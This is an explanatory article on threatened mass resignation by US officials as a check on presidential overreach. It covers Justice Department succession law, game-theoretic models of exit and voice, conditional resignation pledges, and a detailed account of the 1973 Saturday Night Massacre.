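# Threatened mass resignation by officials as a check on executive overreach

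## What a resignation threat is and how the US Justice Department is led

Officials in the US government cannot veto an order from the president, but they can threaten to resign over it. A *resignation threat* is a statement by an official to a superior that the official will resign if a planned act goes ahead. A *mass resignation threat* is one that several officials make together, so that the president would face all their departures at once. The best-documented American confrontations of this kind took place at the Department of Justice: the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, the surveillance dispute of March 2004 and the standoff of January 2021.

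Defenders of such threats see them as a check on *executive overreach*, meaning the use of executive power beyond its legal limits or for ends the office does not allow. One difficulty is that when officials make the threat, they are usually the only people who have judged the order unlawful. A court or an inquiry may agree with them years later, or may never examine the matter. The threat also has no legal force, so the president can go ahead anyway, and the officials must then resign or show that they were bluffing.

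### Ways of objecting from inside a government

An old maxim holds that officials who object to a policy on moral grounds should "obey or resign". Many ethicists find this too stark, according to a Brown University discussion of George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state. When the Reagan administration announced lie detector tests for every official with access to highly classified information, Shultz told reporters that he would leave the day the government told him it did not trust him. The White House quickly backed down. Only one official made this threat, and he never had to carry it out.

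Shultz's threat was also unusual, because officials seldom resign over policy and seldom threaten to, least of all in public. From August 1985 he repeatedly objected to the sale of arms to Iran, but he did not threaten to resign over it. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson later faulted him for threatening to resign when his personal honour was at stake but not when the administration was violating democratic principles.

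Officials have several other ways to object, and the costs fall differently in each.

| Form of dissent | What the official does | Cost to the official | Cost to the executive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resignation threat | Tells a superior beforehand that the act will mean a resignation | None if the superior gives way; otherwise the job or some credibility | Must choose between the act and the official |
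| Resignation in protest | Leaves over an order or policy and publicly gives that as the reason | The job, and any further say inside | A vacancy and bad publicity, often too late to affect the decision |
| Plain refusal | Stays in the post and declines to carry out the order | Probable dismissal | Delay, and the need to fire someone or reassign the task |
| Leaking | Passes information to the press in secret | Dismissal if caught, and possibly prosecution | Exposure without warning, and distrust among staff |
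| Whistleblowing | Reports suspected wrongdoing through a channel with legal protection | Risk of retaliation, and a long wait | An investigation that it may not control |
| Slow-walking | Delays the work without openly refusing | Little, unless a superior notices | Lost time, often with no clear culprit |
| Striking | Stops work together with colleagues, without giving up the job | For federal employees, dismissal and possibly prosecution | The loss of many people's work at once |

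If a threat works, the official keeps the job and the president can back down in private. In practice the forms overlap. Someone who refuses an order may offer to resign in the same conversation, and a failed threat becomes a resignation in protest if the official leaves and explains why.

Whistleblowing, striking and resigning also differ legally. Congress created an office for federal whistleblowers in 1978, but President Trump tried to fire its head within weeks of returning to office. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that his lawyers went to the Supreme Court when a judge temporarily blocked the dismissal. Federal employees have no right to strike. Under 5 U.S.C. § 7311, nobody who strikes against the government may hold a federal job, and in 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking. A civilian official can almost always resign lawfully,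 which is surely part of resignation's appeal to government lawyers.

### The department's leaders and who can dismiss them

The attorney general heads the Department of Justice. The deputy attorney general is second in command and the associate attorney general third. The solicitor general represents the government in the Supreme Court. Eleven assistant attorneys general rank below them, most of whom run a division, such as the Criminal Division or the Civil Rights Division. One of them heads the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. US attorneys lead the department's prosecuting offices in the 94 federal court districts. Each has a staff of between a couple of dozen and several hundred assistant US attorneys.

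The president appoints all of these leaders with the consent of the Senate. The president picks the White House counsel, an in-house lawyer who works outside the department, without that consent, as the law professors Pam Karlan and Anne Joseph O'Connell discuss in Stanford Law School's *Who Fills In When Federal Jobs Are Vacant?*. The counsel is one of the people who ask OLC for opinions. A president who dislikes the department's answer can also ask the counsel for another, though the counsel's answer does not carry OLC's authority.

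The president can dismiss any of these people without giving a reason. By statute, each US attorney "is subject to removal by the President," as quoted by Lawfare, and no law shields the others. The Supreme Court strengthened the president's position further in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026. The case concerned members of the Federal Trade Commission, whom Congress had protected from dismissal without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that officers who wield executive power must answer to the president through his power to remove them at will. After that ruling, it is hard to see how Congress could give an attorney general secure tenure, so an official who wants to resist cannot count on keeping the job.

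Career prosecutors, such as assistant US attorneys, are civil servants whom the department hires on merit. Congress has given civil servants some protection against dismissal, but the Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether its reasoning invalidates those protections.

### How an acting successor takes over

A president who loses an official over an order needs a *willing successor*, someone who can lawfully take over the post and will carry out the order. Two laws determine who is eligible.

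One statute, 28 U.S.C. § 508, covers only who fills in as attorney general. The deputy attorney general is first in line, then the associate attorney general, and a department regulation, 28 C.F.R. § 0.137, places the solicitor general next. Todd Blanche led the department this way in mid-2026, as the Senate-confirmed deputy. While the Senate was considering his nomination as attorney general, Broyde (2026) argued in *Why it doesn’t matter if Todd Blanche gets confirmed as attorney general* that Blanche could go on running the department whatever the senators decided. The Senate confirmed him in August by 50 votes to 49.

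The other law, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, or Vacancies Act, covers Senate-confirmed posts across the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) describes three ways to fill them temporarily. By default, the "first assistant", in practice the top deputy, becomes the acting officer. The president may instead choose anyone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee of the same agency who worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy and whose pay is at least equivalent to GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal scale. The acting officer can normally serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy, and longer while a nomination is pending, which is ample time to sign a disputed order.

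OLC holds that the president may use the Vacancies Act even when § 508 already supplies a successor. In 2018 Trump passed over the deputy attorney general and named Matthew Whitaker, the departing attorney general's chief of staff, as acting attorney general. OLC defended the choice in an opinion, on the ground that Whitaker had served in the department at a senior enough pay level for over a year.

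These rules limit what a mass resignation threat can do. If the attorney general, the deputy, the associate and the solicitor general all resigned on one afternoon, the president could still turn to a cabinet secretary from another department, a Senate-confirmed US attorney, or one of the many senior Justice Department lawyers who meet the pay and service requirements. He will almost always have someone who is legally eligible, but he may not have anyone eligible who is willing, or enough time to find such a person.

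Resigning can even make the president's legal position easier. The Vacancies Act applies when an officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and some lawyers argue that this wording does not cover officers the president fires. The Congressional Research Service considers the phrase fairly broad, but the question remains unsettled. By resigning instead of refusing and waiting to be fired, an official removes this possible ground for challenging the replacement's authority.

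Courts enforce the limits on acting officials, but slowly. Sheehan (2026), in *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors*, describes one case. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi made Sigal Chattah interim US attorney for Nevada, a role limited to 120 days. Just before the time ran out, Chattah resigned, Bondi named her first assistant, and she continued as acting US attorney. That September a district judge disqualified her from several cases but left the indictments standing. In August 2026 an appeals court agreed with the judge, ruling that someone who becomes first assistant after the vacancy arises cannot take over by default. The same month, CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* (2026) reported a similar defeat for the administration in New York. Chattah was still running her office in late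 November because the ruling was on hold while the Supreme Court considered whether to hear the administration's appeal.

The penalty for breaking the Vacancies Act is also narrow. An unlawful acting officer's actions have "no force or effect", but several appeals courts apply that rule only to duties that the officeholder cannot delegate. One of those courts acknowledged that its reading leaves the Act with a "vanishingly small" scope. Another appeals court, however, has held that the department may not hand all the functions of a vacant office to someone who could not lawfully be its acting head. For now, a president who wants to replace an official quickly has little reason to fear that a court will undo his choice of successor in time to matter.

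### Why the confrontations happen at the Justice Department

A president can pursue much of his policy through whichever officials agree with him. The Justice Department is harder to bypass, because some acts require something only its people can supply.

Sometimes the law requires a particular official's signature. Congress has specified, for example, which officials may authorise a request for a wiretap in a criminal investigation. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the attorney general's executive assistant had approved the request instead, and the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use the evidence. Such a requirement gives the named official leverage, but only while they hold the post, because a lawful acting attorney general can sign what the previous one refused to sign.

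The Department of Justice's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* defines the core function of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) as giving "controlling advice" to executive branch officials on important questions of law. OLC also reviews executive orders before the president signs them. Agencies and their staff rely on OLC's opinions when they do something legally risky, since a person who followed its advice in good faith has a strong defence if the act later turns out to be illegal. OLC's authority is delegated by the attorney general, so a new attorney general or a new head of the office can reverse an opinion. But a reversal probably won't reassure the people who have to act on it if it comes days after the previous head resigned.

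Prosecutions need lawyers willing to sign them. In 2025 Lindsey Halligan, an insurance lawyer who had never been a prosecutor, became interim US attorney for the Eastern District of Virginia. She obtained indictments of James Comey, a former director of the FBI, and Letitia James, the attorney general of New York. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed*, Halligan appeared alone before the grand jury in each case and was the only prosecutor to sign. One willing person was therefore enough to bring the charges. But a judge found her appointment unlawful and dismissed both cases. The ruling allowed the department to refile them, but legal scholars and former prosecutors interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Defense of Top Prosecutors Tees Up Debate for Supreme Court* said the department would first have to find lawyers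 in the office willing to sign.

### Four questions to ask of each case

The confrontations differ in their law and their personalities, but it helps to ask the same things of each.

- What did the executive need from these officials? If the law requires their signature or opinion, they have something to withhold. If the president only wanted their approval, he can do without it.
- Did a willing successor exist? This is the sharpest form of a wider matter, *replaceability*: how quickly and cheaply the executive can get the same work or signature from someone else.
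- Who would learn of the departures? Congress, the courts and the voters cannot react to resignations they never hear about. One official who leaves quietly may pass for a retirement; a dozen on the same day will not.
- What changed afterwards? A president may drop the order, amend it, or wait and reach the same result by another route. He may also have had other reasons to retreat, in which case the threat deserves only part of the credit.

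## Models of when a threat to resign works

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, voice, and loyalty* (1970), supplied most of the vocabulary that later writers use for this subject. People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a government can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, because whoever ignores it may lose a customer or a member. But easy exit can also weaken voice. When parents move their children from a bad public school to a private one, the school loses its most demanding critics, and its managers may welcome the loss.

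Hirschman described loyalty as an attachment that delays leaving, so that someone who could leave stays and argues for a while. If the attachment is too strong, nobody believes that the person will ever leave. Writing during the Vietnam War, he noted that officials who opposed the war rarely resigned over it. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could then discount them.

The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that this framework treats two separate decisions as one, whether to leave and whether to speak up. Someone can therefore leave silently, as most departing officials do, or resign in protest. In these terms, officials who threaten to resign are using voice while keeping exit as an option.

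### When a government gives way

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns these ideas into a game between a government and a citizen. The game also fits a president and an official with little change. The government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen. She can leave, which is worth E to her, accept the loss in silence, which is worth 0, or complain, which lowers her payoff by c. If she complains, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she must choose again between leaving and staying. The government gains an extra L whenever she stays.

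Solving such a game starts with the last move. A citizen whom the government has ignored will leave only if E is above zero. If it isn't, the government knows she will stay whatever happens, so it ignores her. If she would leave, the government can either keep the 1 and lose her or give back the 1 and keep L, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. Knowing this, she complains only if getting her way, less the cost of complaining, is worth at least as much as leaving at once.

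In a simple model, a threat to resign works if the official would rather resign than stay on under the order, and the president values keeping her more than he values the order. Her sincerity satisfies only the first condition. How much the president would lose by her leaving depends largely on how hard she is to replace, so an official whose work a dozen others could do has little influence even if she is determined to leave. Ronald Reagan's quick retreat over lie detector tests after George Shultz threatened to resign fits the model, since Reagan presumably valued Shultz more than the tests.

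The citizen in this game can also stand for a group, but Clark and colleagues assume that the group can already act together. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a critique of this and similar models, objects that getting people to act together is the central part of politics, and that people with no way out are sometimes the readiest to organise. Officials, however, can nearly always resign. Their danger is closer to the one in the school example, where objectors leave one by one and each departure is too small to matter. A mass resignation threat is an attempt to hold back those departures so that they would happen together.

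### A model in which quitting does not stop the policy

Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, ask when a civil servant will quit over a policy that a president imposes on her agency. Their model has a president, a bureaucrat, and two periods with an election between them. Policies are points on a line, with the existing policy at zero, a left-wing president's preferred policy to its left, and a right-wing president's to its right. The bureaucrat is either a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who only wants the job. The model starts with a zealot in post. The account below assumes she is on the right, and the results for a left-wing zealot are the mirror image.

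Each period runs through seven stages.

1. Chance, with known odds, decides which side wins the presidency.
2. The president and the bureaucrat each choose how much effort to put into working out a new policy.
3. Each effort succeeds or fails. Effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the probability of success, and its cost is the square of the effort.
4. The bureaucrat offers the president a proposal.
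5. The president picks the final policy, which may be his own, hers or the existing one.
6. The bureaucrat either stays and helps to carry the policy out or quits. If she quits, a slacker replaces her and the policy goes ahead.
7. Both players receive their payoffs.

Quitting doesn't change the policy, so a bureaucrat needs another reason to quit. Cameron and de Figueiredo call this reason "clean hands", meaning that a bad policy hurts her more if she has to administer it herself. In their model, a bureaucrat who stays gains or loses according to how far the policy moves towards or away from her ideal, while one who quits scores zero. Quitting also gives up any influence over later policy. She therefore quits only when her loss from carrying out the current policy exceeds what she can expect to gain by still being there in the next period.

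This rule makes moderates quit and extremists stay. If a left-wing president moves policy 0.2 to the left, it ends up exactly 0.2 further from the ideal of every bureaucrat on the right, so the moderate and the extremist suffer the same loss. But the extremist can hope for more later, because he badly wants policy to move right and would work hard for that under a friendly president, while the moderate is fairly content with things as they are.

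The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The right-wing president's ideal is 0.75, and he has an even chance of winning the next election.

| Bureaucrat's ideal policy | Loss from carrying out the hostile policy | Expected gain from still being there next period | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.375 | 0.20 | Less than 0.01 | Quits |
| 0.75, the same as the right-wing president's | 0.20 | About 0.14 | Quits |
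| 1.5 or more | 0.20 | About 0.25 | Stays |

In this case, even a bureaucrat who agrees entirely with the next president from her own side quits. More people would wait if their side had better odds of winning the election, or if the current president's policy were less extreme. A small group of moderates also stay on under a president from their own side who has gone too far for them, because they hope to have a moderating influence later.

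In Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, if the presidency alternates between two extreme sides, each new president drives out moderates who care about policy. The agency is eventually left with extremists waiting for their own side to return and slackers who do little under any president. This result formalizes the familiar complaint that resignations leave worse people in post. The president who causes the departures hardly suffers from them, because he gets the policy he wanted and the loss of capable staff falls mainly on a later president of the other party. Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude that presidents have good reason to keep imposing policy from the centre despite the damage.

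The studies cited for the model's general pattern give only mixed support to its details. They found that more civil servants leave after the White House changes party, especially at senior levels and among those whose views differ most from the new president's. This confirms that politics affects who leaves. But the model predicts that the most extreme opponents will wait, and the studies appear to have found the opposite. Because they counted all departures, they are not a clean test of who resigns in protest.

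The model fits appointees, the main figures in most Justice Department confrontations, less exactly than it fits civil servants. Cameron and de Figueiredo think it may cover some appointees, and mention James Mattis, who resigned as secretary of defense in December 2018 over Donald Trump's sudden change of Syria policy. Presidents choose their appointees, so serious disagreements should be rarer. But when one arises, an appointee has less reason to wait, because she will probably lose her post when the president leaves office.

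In this model, quitting does not check the president, because stage 6 guarantees that someone will carry out the policy. Quitting in large numbers makes no difference. The model assumes that all the zealots in an agency want the same thing, so if one prefers to leave, they all do, and a slacker still steps in.

A mass resignation threat matters only if that guarantee fails and the president can't get the work or the signature after the objectors leave. In the model, the threat comes before any resignations and before the president settles on a policy at stage 5, so he has a chance to change his mind. But the warning alone would give him no reason to do so if he could replace everyone the same day, no matter how many officials planned to leave.

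### Whether to join a threat

Suppose the officials would be hard to replace if enough of them resigned. Each one still has to decide whether to take the risk. The following numbers, again illustrative, show how an official might score the possible outcomes.

| | President withdraws the order | Order goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She kept quiet and stayed | 0 | −6 |
| She threatened to resign | 0 | −10, because she has to go |

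Suppose also that the group cannot succeed without her. If she keeps quiet, the order goes ahead and she scores −6. If she joins, there is a probability p that enough colleagues join too, in which case the president withdraws the order and she scores 0. Otherwise the order goes ahead, she loses her job and she scores −10. Her expected score from joining is −10 × (1 − p), which equals −6 when p is 0.4, so she should threaten to resign only if she thinks p is higher than that.

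That condition can be hard to meet. If the threat needs five people and each of the other four independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is barely enough. If it needs ten people, each of the other nine has to be about 90% likely to join. Officials who all want to stop the order may therefore do nothing because each doubts that the others will join. The same officials might act if they had talked to each other first. Both outcomes are stable, in that no official would do better by acting differently alone.

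The 40% comes from the gap between the two bad outcomes. She would need only a 10% chance of success if the order were so grave that staying scored −9, but 80% if it were a minor matter and staying scored −2. Some officials, like the bureaucrats in the previous model who quit to avoid complicity, would feel worse staying than going, so they will resign whatever their colleagues do. Two or three people like that can start a larger movement, because each one who commits openly raises everyone else's estimate of p and may bring in officials who would never have gone first.

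If enough colleagues have already threatened to resign, an official is tempted to keep quiet, let them take the risk and enjoy the same result. Economists call this free-riding. It matters most when the group is large and the number needed is uncertain.

The example also assumes that she would carry out the threat, although her scores favor staying. Once the order has gone ahead, she loses 6 points by staying and 10 by resigning, so a president who knew her scores would expect her to back down. Willingness to carry out the threat is the first condition in the game by Clark and colleagues, and she doesn't meet it. To meet it, she needs something that makes backing down worse than resigning. A signed letter might be enough, or a promise to colleagues whose respect she would lose, provided that the embarrassment of backing down would take more than 4 points from her.

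### What a conditional pledge changes

A *conditional pledge* is a promise to resign that binds only if a stated number of others promise the same. It addresses an official's doubt about whether her colleagues will join her. If too few people sign, nobody has to resign, and she scores −6, the same as if she had kept quiet. If enough sign, the group makes its threat. As long as the president is certain to give way to a threat of that size, signing cannot leave her worse off, and her decision no longer depends on p.

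A pledge to resign once enough officials have signed can fail in several ways. Someone has to hold and count the signatures, and if the list leaks before it is long enough, the president can dismiss the people on it. If the organisers set the required number too low, a group too small to matter will be committed to resigning. If they set it too high, the pledge may never take effect, even though enough people have signed to stop the order. The pledge also has no legal force, so the signers have to trust each other to keep it.

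Even if a pledge is run perfectly, the president may go ahead with the order after enough officials have signed. Let q be the probability that he does. The signers then have to resign and score −10, but if he backs down they score 0. The expected score from a pledge that takes effect is −10q, compared with −6 for letting the order proceed, so signing has the higher expected score only if q is below 60%.

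Without a pledge, the official's threat succeeds only if enough colleagues join (probability p) and the president then gives way (probability 1 − q), so she speaks up only if p × (1 − q) exceeds 40%. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that enough colleagues will join and a 40% chance that the president would defy them. The product is 36%, so she keeps quiet. With a conditional pledge, she can ignore the risk that too few colleagues join. She considers only the chance that the president gives way to a large enough group, which is 60%, well above the 40% she needs, so she signs.

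### How easily the president can find a willing successor

The value of q depends largely on whether the president can find a willing successor. For example, suppose ten people could lawfully fill the post, and each would independently refuse the order with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the president still has about a 65% chance of finding someone willing.

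If the president goes ahead whenever he can find a willing successor, the chance that he goes ahead (q) is about 65%. That is above the 60% limit for the conditional pledge, so the officials would do better not to sign it, even though nine in ten of their possible replacements agree with them.

The president's chance of success rises with the number of candidates he can ask, to 88% with twenty and above 99% with fifty. The Vacancies Act gives a president a large pool, so on these assumptions he would almost always succeed eventually. He can also start with the person he thinks most likely to agree. If the task needs only one signature, as Lindsey Halligan's indictments did, that person's agreement is enough.

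If the executive needs the order carried out tonight and can approach only three people, his chance of finding a willing one falls to 27%. Officials therefore have more leverage if they threaten to resign close to a deadline than if they give a month's notice, although a late threat also leaves them less time to bring in colleagues.

The most important assumption is that officials decide independently. Lawyers who trained in the same department, read the same legal opinion and watched the same colleagues resign are unlikely to do so. In the extreme case, they all follow a common norm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the norm holds and everyone refuses, and a 10% chance that it has collapsed and nobody refuses. Each person still refuses with probability 0.9, but the president's chance of finding a willing successor is now only 10%, however many candidates he asks, because they all give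 the same answer.

Real norms are looser than that. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that the norm is strong, in which case each person refuses with probability 0.99, and a 20% chance that it is weak, in which case each refuses with probability 0.54. The average probability of refusal is still 0.9, and the president's chance is about 28%.

| How the ten possible successors decide | Chance that any one refuses | Chance that the president finds a willing one | Does the pledge pay? |
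| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 90% | 65% | No |
| Under a norm that is usually strong | 90% | 28% | Yes |
| All together | 90% | 10% | Yes |

A shared norm can make a threat succeed that would otherwise fail, even if the average official is no braver. Each resignation may also strengthen the norm. The third person the president asks knows that two others have refused, and may be reluctant to become known as the one who agreed.

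Shared influences can also lead officials to comply. If everyone in the line of succession fears dismissal, or owes the post to the president personally, they may all agree to carry out the order. A president who has time can bring this about by filling the line with loyal people before giving the order. A norm's success against one president is therefore weak evidence that it will work against the next.

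### What only cases can settle

The models make some predictions that can be tested against records of real confrontations. Threats should work best when the president needs particular people soon and the officials could count on each other before speaking up. They should fail when the president needs only one willing person, however many others leave. A lone official who is hard enough to replace should sometimes win.

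These models don't show how often those conditions occur. The scores of −6 and −10 and the figure of 0.9 are invented. Nobody has measured how likely a senior government lawyer is to refuse an unlawful order, or how closely one lawyer's refusal depends on another's. The models also leave out most of the public. Cameron and de Figueiredo concentrate on a president whom Congress does not constrain. They discuss what happens when Congress does constrain him, but in their model a wave of resignations cannot alarm Congress into acting. A president might give way to a threat because he fears impeachment or losing an election, even if a willing successor is available.

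Recorded cases also cannot give a simple success rate for these threats. Clark and colleagues extend their game by letting the government decide at the start whether to take anything from the citizen. A government that depends on the citizen and knows she would leave never tries. By the same reasoning, a president who can foresee that his attorney general would resign may drop an idea before anyone writes it down, so the success goes unrecorded. Officials who know they are easy to replace may carry out an order without objecting, and historians seldom learn of those cases either.

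Open confrontations happen mostly when one side has misjudged the other. The officials may overestimate how much the president needs them, or the president may not believe that they will leave. A list of famous threats is therefore a poor sample for estimating how often threats work. Better evidence comes from notes, draft letters and testimony that show what each side believed at the time, who else was ready to leave, and what the president did once he found out.

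## The Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973

On Saturday, October 20, 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the Justice Department to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and the deputy attorney general refused and left office. The solicitor general carried out the order that evening. Letters, testimony and memoirs from most of the people involved give a fairly clear picture of what each side knew beforehand.

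### The prosecutor and the promise

In June 1972, agents of Nixon's re-election committee broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in Washington's Watergate complex. By the end of April 1973, White House officials were suspected of a cover-up, and the attorney general and two of Nixon's closest aides had resigned. Nixon nominated Elliot Richardson as the new attorney general. The Senate Judiciary Committee insisted on a special prosecutor, and Richardson chose Cox, a Harvard law professor who had been John F. Kennedy's solicitor general.

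The *Watergate Special Prosecution Force Report* (1975), the prosecutors' history, sets out the terms. Cox could decide whether to contest a claim of executive privilege, the president's asserted right to keep his dealings with advisers confidential. Richardson promised not to "countermand or interfere with" Cox's decisions, and to remove him only for "extraordinary improprieties". The department then issued these terms as a regulation. At his own confirmation, William Ruckelshaus, who became deputy attorney general in September, endorsed the limit on removing Cox. Nixon had chosen Robert Bork as solicitor general before he chose Richardson, and Bork had made the Senate no promises about Cox.

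The attorney general had appointed Cox, so dismissing him required the signature of an attorney general or acting attorney general. Richardson, as attorney general, could refuse to sign.

### The dispute over the tapes

On July 16, 1973, a former White House aide told a Senate committee that Nixon had installed a system to record his own conversations. Cox asked for nine of the recordings, which could show whether Nixon had taken part in the cover-up. When Nixon refused, Cox subpoenaed them on behalf of the grand jury. Nixon's lawyers argued that Cox belonged to the executive branch and could see presidential papers only if the president agreed. Judge John Sirica ordered Nixon to hand the tapes to the court, and on October 12 an appeals court upheld the order with some changes.

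Nixon had until October 19 to take the case to the Supreme Court. Instead he proposed that Senator John Stennis, a Democrat from Mississippi, listen to the tapes and verify a written summary for the prosecutors. In return, Cox would have to stop going to court for other tapes. Cox objected that a trial judge would probably not admit an edited summary as evidence, and that he could not investigate thoroughly without further tapes.

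### What Richardson had warned

The journalist Barry Sussman, in *Extract 5*, from his book *The Great Cover-Up*, says that Nixon announced privately in early October that Cox would be fired, at least twelve days before the order. Richardson knew by Monday, October 15, when he told his deputy, Ruckelshaus, that the president wanted to fire Cox. Ruckelshaus replied that Nixon would never do it because the American people would not tolerate it. In *Best of 2012*, Ruckelshaus (2012) admitted that he had misjudged Nixon, though he had correctly predicted the public's reaction.

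Papers Past's *Facing the problem of the tapes*, a newspaper serial printed in New Zealand in 1976, gives the most detailed account of Richardson's week. It recounts private conversations and thoughts without naming its informants, so its details deserve some caution. On Thursday, October 18, Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, told Richardson that Cox should be out if Cox refused the Stennis plan. Richardson answered that he could accept Cox resigning voluntarily but could not fire him for refusing. That night he wrote "Why I Must Resign" at the top of a legal pad. His first reason was his promise to the Senate. He also noted that the plan offered Cox less than what two courts had already awarded him. Richardson thought the plan was reasonable but did not think rejecting it was grounds for dismissal.

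Richardson had the notes typed and took them to the White House on Friday morning. Haig suggested going ahead with the Stennis plan and leaving Cox in place, so Richardson kept the notes in his pocket. The deal collapsed that evening, when Nixon sent Richardson a letter directing him to tell Cox to make no further attempts to get tapes through the courts. Richardson read the letter to Cox over the telephone and added that he was not giving the order himself.

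The White House therefore had two days' warning that Richardson would not fire Cox. Haig could probably have guessed that Richardson would resign, but in the serial Richardson writes this down and does not say it. By Sussman's account, he first said explicitly that he would resign on Saturday afternoon, after Haig had telephoned with the order. This was a threat, because Cox was still in office, but Nixon had already committed himself. The threat, which had mostly been a warning that Richardson would refuse the order, failed, and he resigned later that day.

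The warning may have worked briefly, since Haig dropped the plan to fire Cox on Friday morning. But the delay also suited Nixon. While Richardson stayed, the White House could present the Stennis plan as a compromise that the attorney general accepted, and by the end of the afternoon it had also won over the two leading members of the Senate Watergate committee. Ruckelshaus later concluded that Nixon had always meant either to force Cox to resign or to get Richardson to fire him.

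A firmer threat probably would not have worked. In the game by Clark and colleagues, a government gives way only if it values keeping the citizen more than what it must give up. Nixon would have had to give up recordings that showed his own part in the cover-up, and he was unlikely to do that to keep an attorney general. He also did not face a threat of mass resignation. Ruckelshaus had told Richardson that he would leave too, but apparently neither man warned the White House that they would go together.

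### The afternoon of October 20

On Saturday Cox rejected the plan at a press conference. Haig telephoned Richardson at 2:20 p.m. and told him to fire Cox. Richardson said he could not, and that he would come over and resign. In the Oval Office Nixon brought up the war that had broken out two weeks earlier between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and asked Richardson to think less of his pledge and more of the national interest. Richardson replied that he was thinking of the national interest. He later told an interviewer, "I had the feeling, God, maybe the bombs are going to drop."

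According to a Justice Department chronology in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Robert Bork Nomination* (1987), Nixon asked Richardson to fire Cox at once and wait a week before resigning. Nixon evidently cared about when Richardson left, but he was not willing to keep Cox in order to delay the resignation.

Richardson's resignation letter, printed with Nixon's *Letter Accepting the Resignation of Elliot L. Richardson as Attorney General* (1973), is restrained. He quoted what he had told the Senate and wrote that he could not carry out the order "in the light of these firm and repeated commitments". He did not call the order illegal, and he said he fully respected Nixon's reasons. The White House released the letter the same day, so the public knew at once why he had resigned.

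Haig then called Ruckelshaus, who also refused. Haig made him the same suggestion, to fire Cox now and resign the following week. Ruckelshaus offered to delay his resignation if the president would delay the firing. That would have given Nixon the week of calm he said he needed, but Haig asked to speak to Bork instead.

Accounts differ on whether Ruckelshaus resigned or Nixon dismissed him. The White House press secretary announced a dismissal that evening, and the prosecutors' report and a federal judge's November opinion both treat it as one. But in his *Letter Directing the Acting Attorney General To Discharge the Director* (1973), written that day, Nixon told Bork that he had accepted the resignations of both Richardson and Ruckelshaus. Ruckelshaus recalled sending his letter to the White House along with Richardson's. He supposed that Nixon had not accepted it, but on the following Monday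 Nixon said publicly that both men had resigned. Ruckelshaus liked to claim either version, "depending on the audience". *An Original Model of the Independent Counsel Statute* (Gormley, 1998) states that he tried to resign and the president "fired" him, which fits most of this evidence. Either way, his authority passed to Bork.

### Why Bork complied and stayed

Bork was third in command at the Justice Department, and according to Ruckelshaus the chain of command stopped with him. Ruckelshaus thought it unclear what would have happened if Bork had also refused to fire Cox. Bork told Richardson and Ruckelshaus that the White House would certainly find someone to do it in the end. According to the historian Stanley Kutler in Truthdig's *Robert Bork*, Richardson similarly feared that the White House might send over one of its own lawyers to run the department and fire Cox.

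Bork gave several reasons for complying. *Time* magazine quoted him as saying that a president has the right to discharge any member of the executive branch. He had also made no promise to the Senate. And he believed that if he refused, every other official in the department would have to refuse and leave in turn, as the Los Angeles Times' *Take the Watergate Label Off Bork* explained. His first instinct was to fire Cox and then resign, so that nobody would take him for an "apparatchik". He told the Senate in 1987 that Richardson and Ruckelshaus had persuaded him to stay, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bork Defends His ’73 Firing of Cox* reported.

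Richardson and Ruckelshaus both confirmed that they wanted Bork to stay, but it is less clear whether they also wanted him to fire Cox. The 1987 chronology cites later accounts in which Richardson tells him, "You've got to do it." Ruckelshaus wrote that both of them had urged Bork to comply if his conscience allowed, because they were "frankly worried about the stability of the government". But Bork had testified in 1973 that they did not urge him either way. His account is the earliest, and Ruckelshaus's is fairly close to it because it left the decision to Bork's conscience. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nation Owes Bork a ‘Substantial Debt,’ Richardson Asserts*, Richardson told senators in 1987 that Bork had been right to carry out the order.

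The two men who refused to fire Cox helped ensure that a successor would be in place, which may have spared the department much greater disruption. But Nixon never had to look outside the line of succession, so the case cannot show whether a third refusal would have saved Cox's job.

When Ronald Reagan nominated Bork to the Supreme Court in 1987, critics questioned his judgment and backbone, and some were ready to suggest that he had been seeking a promotion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Liberals Likely to Cite Bork’s Firing of Watergate Special Prosecutor Cox*. Bork later wrote in his memoir that Nixon had promised him the next vacancy on the Court, as the ABA Journal's *Bork's posthumous book tells of Nixon's promise after Saturday Night Massacre* reported. But Nixon made the promise after Bork had fired Cox, so it is weak evidence of Bork's motive.

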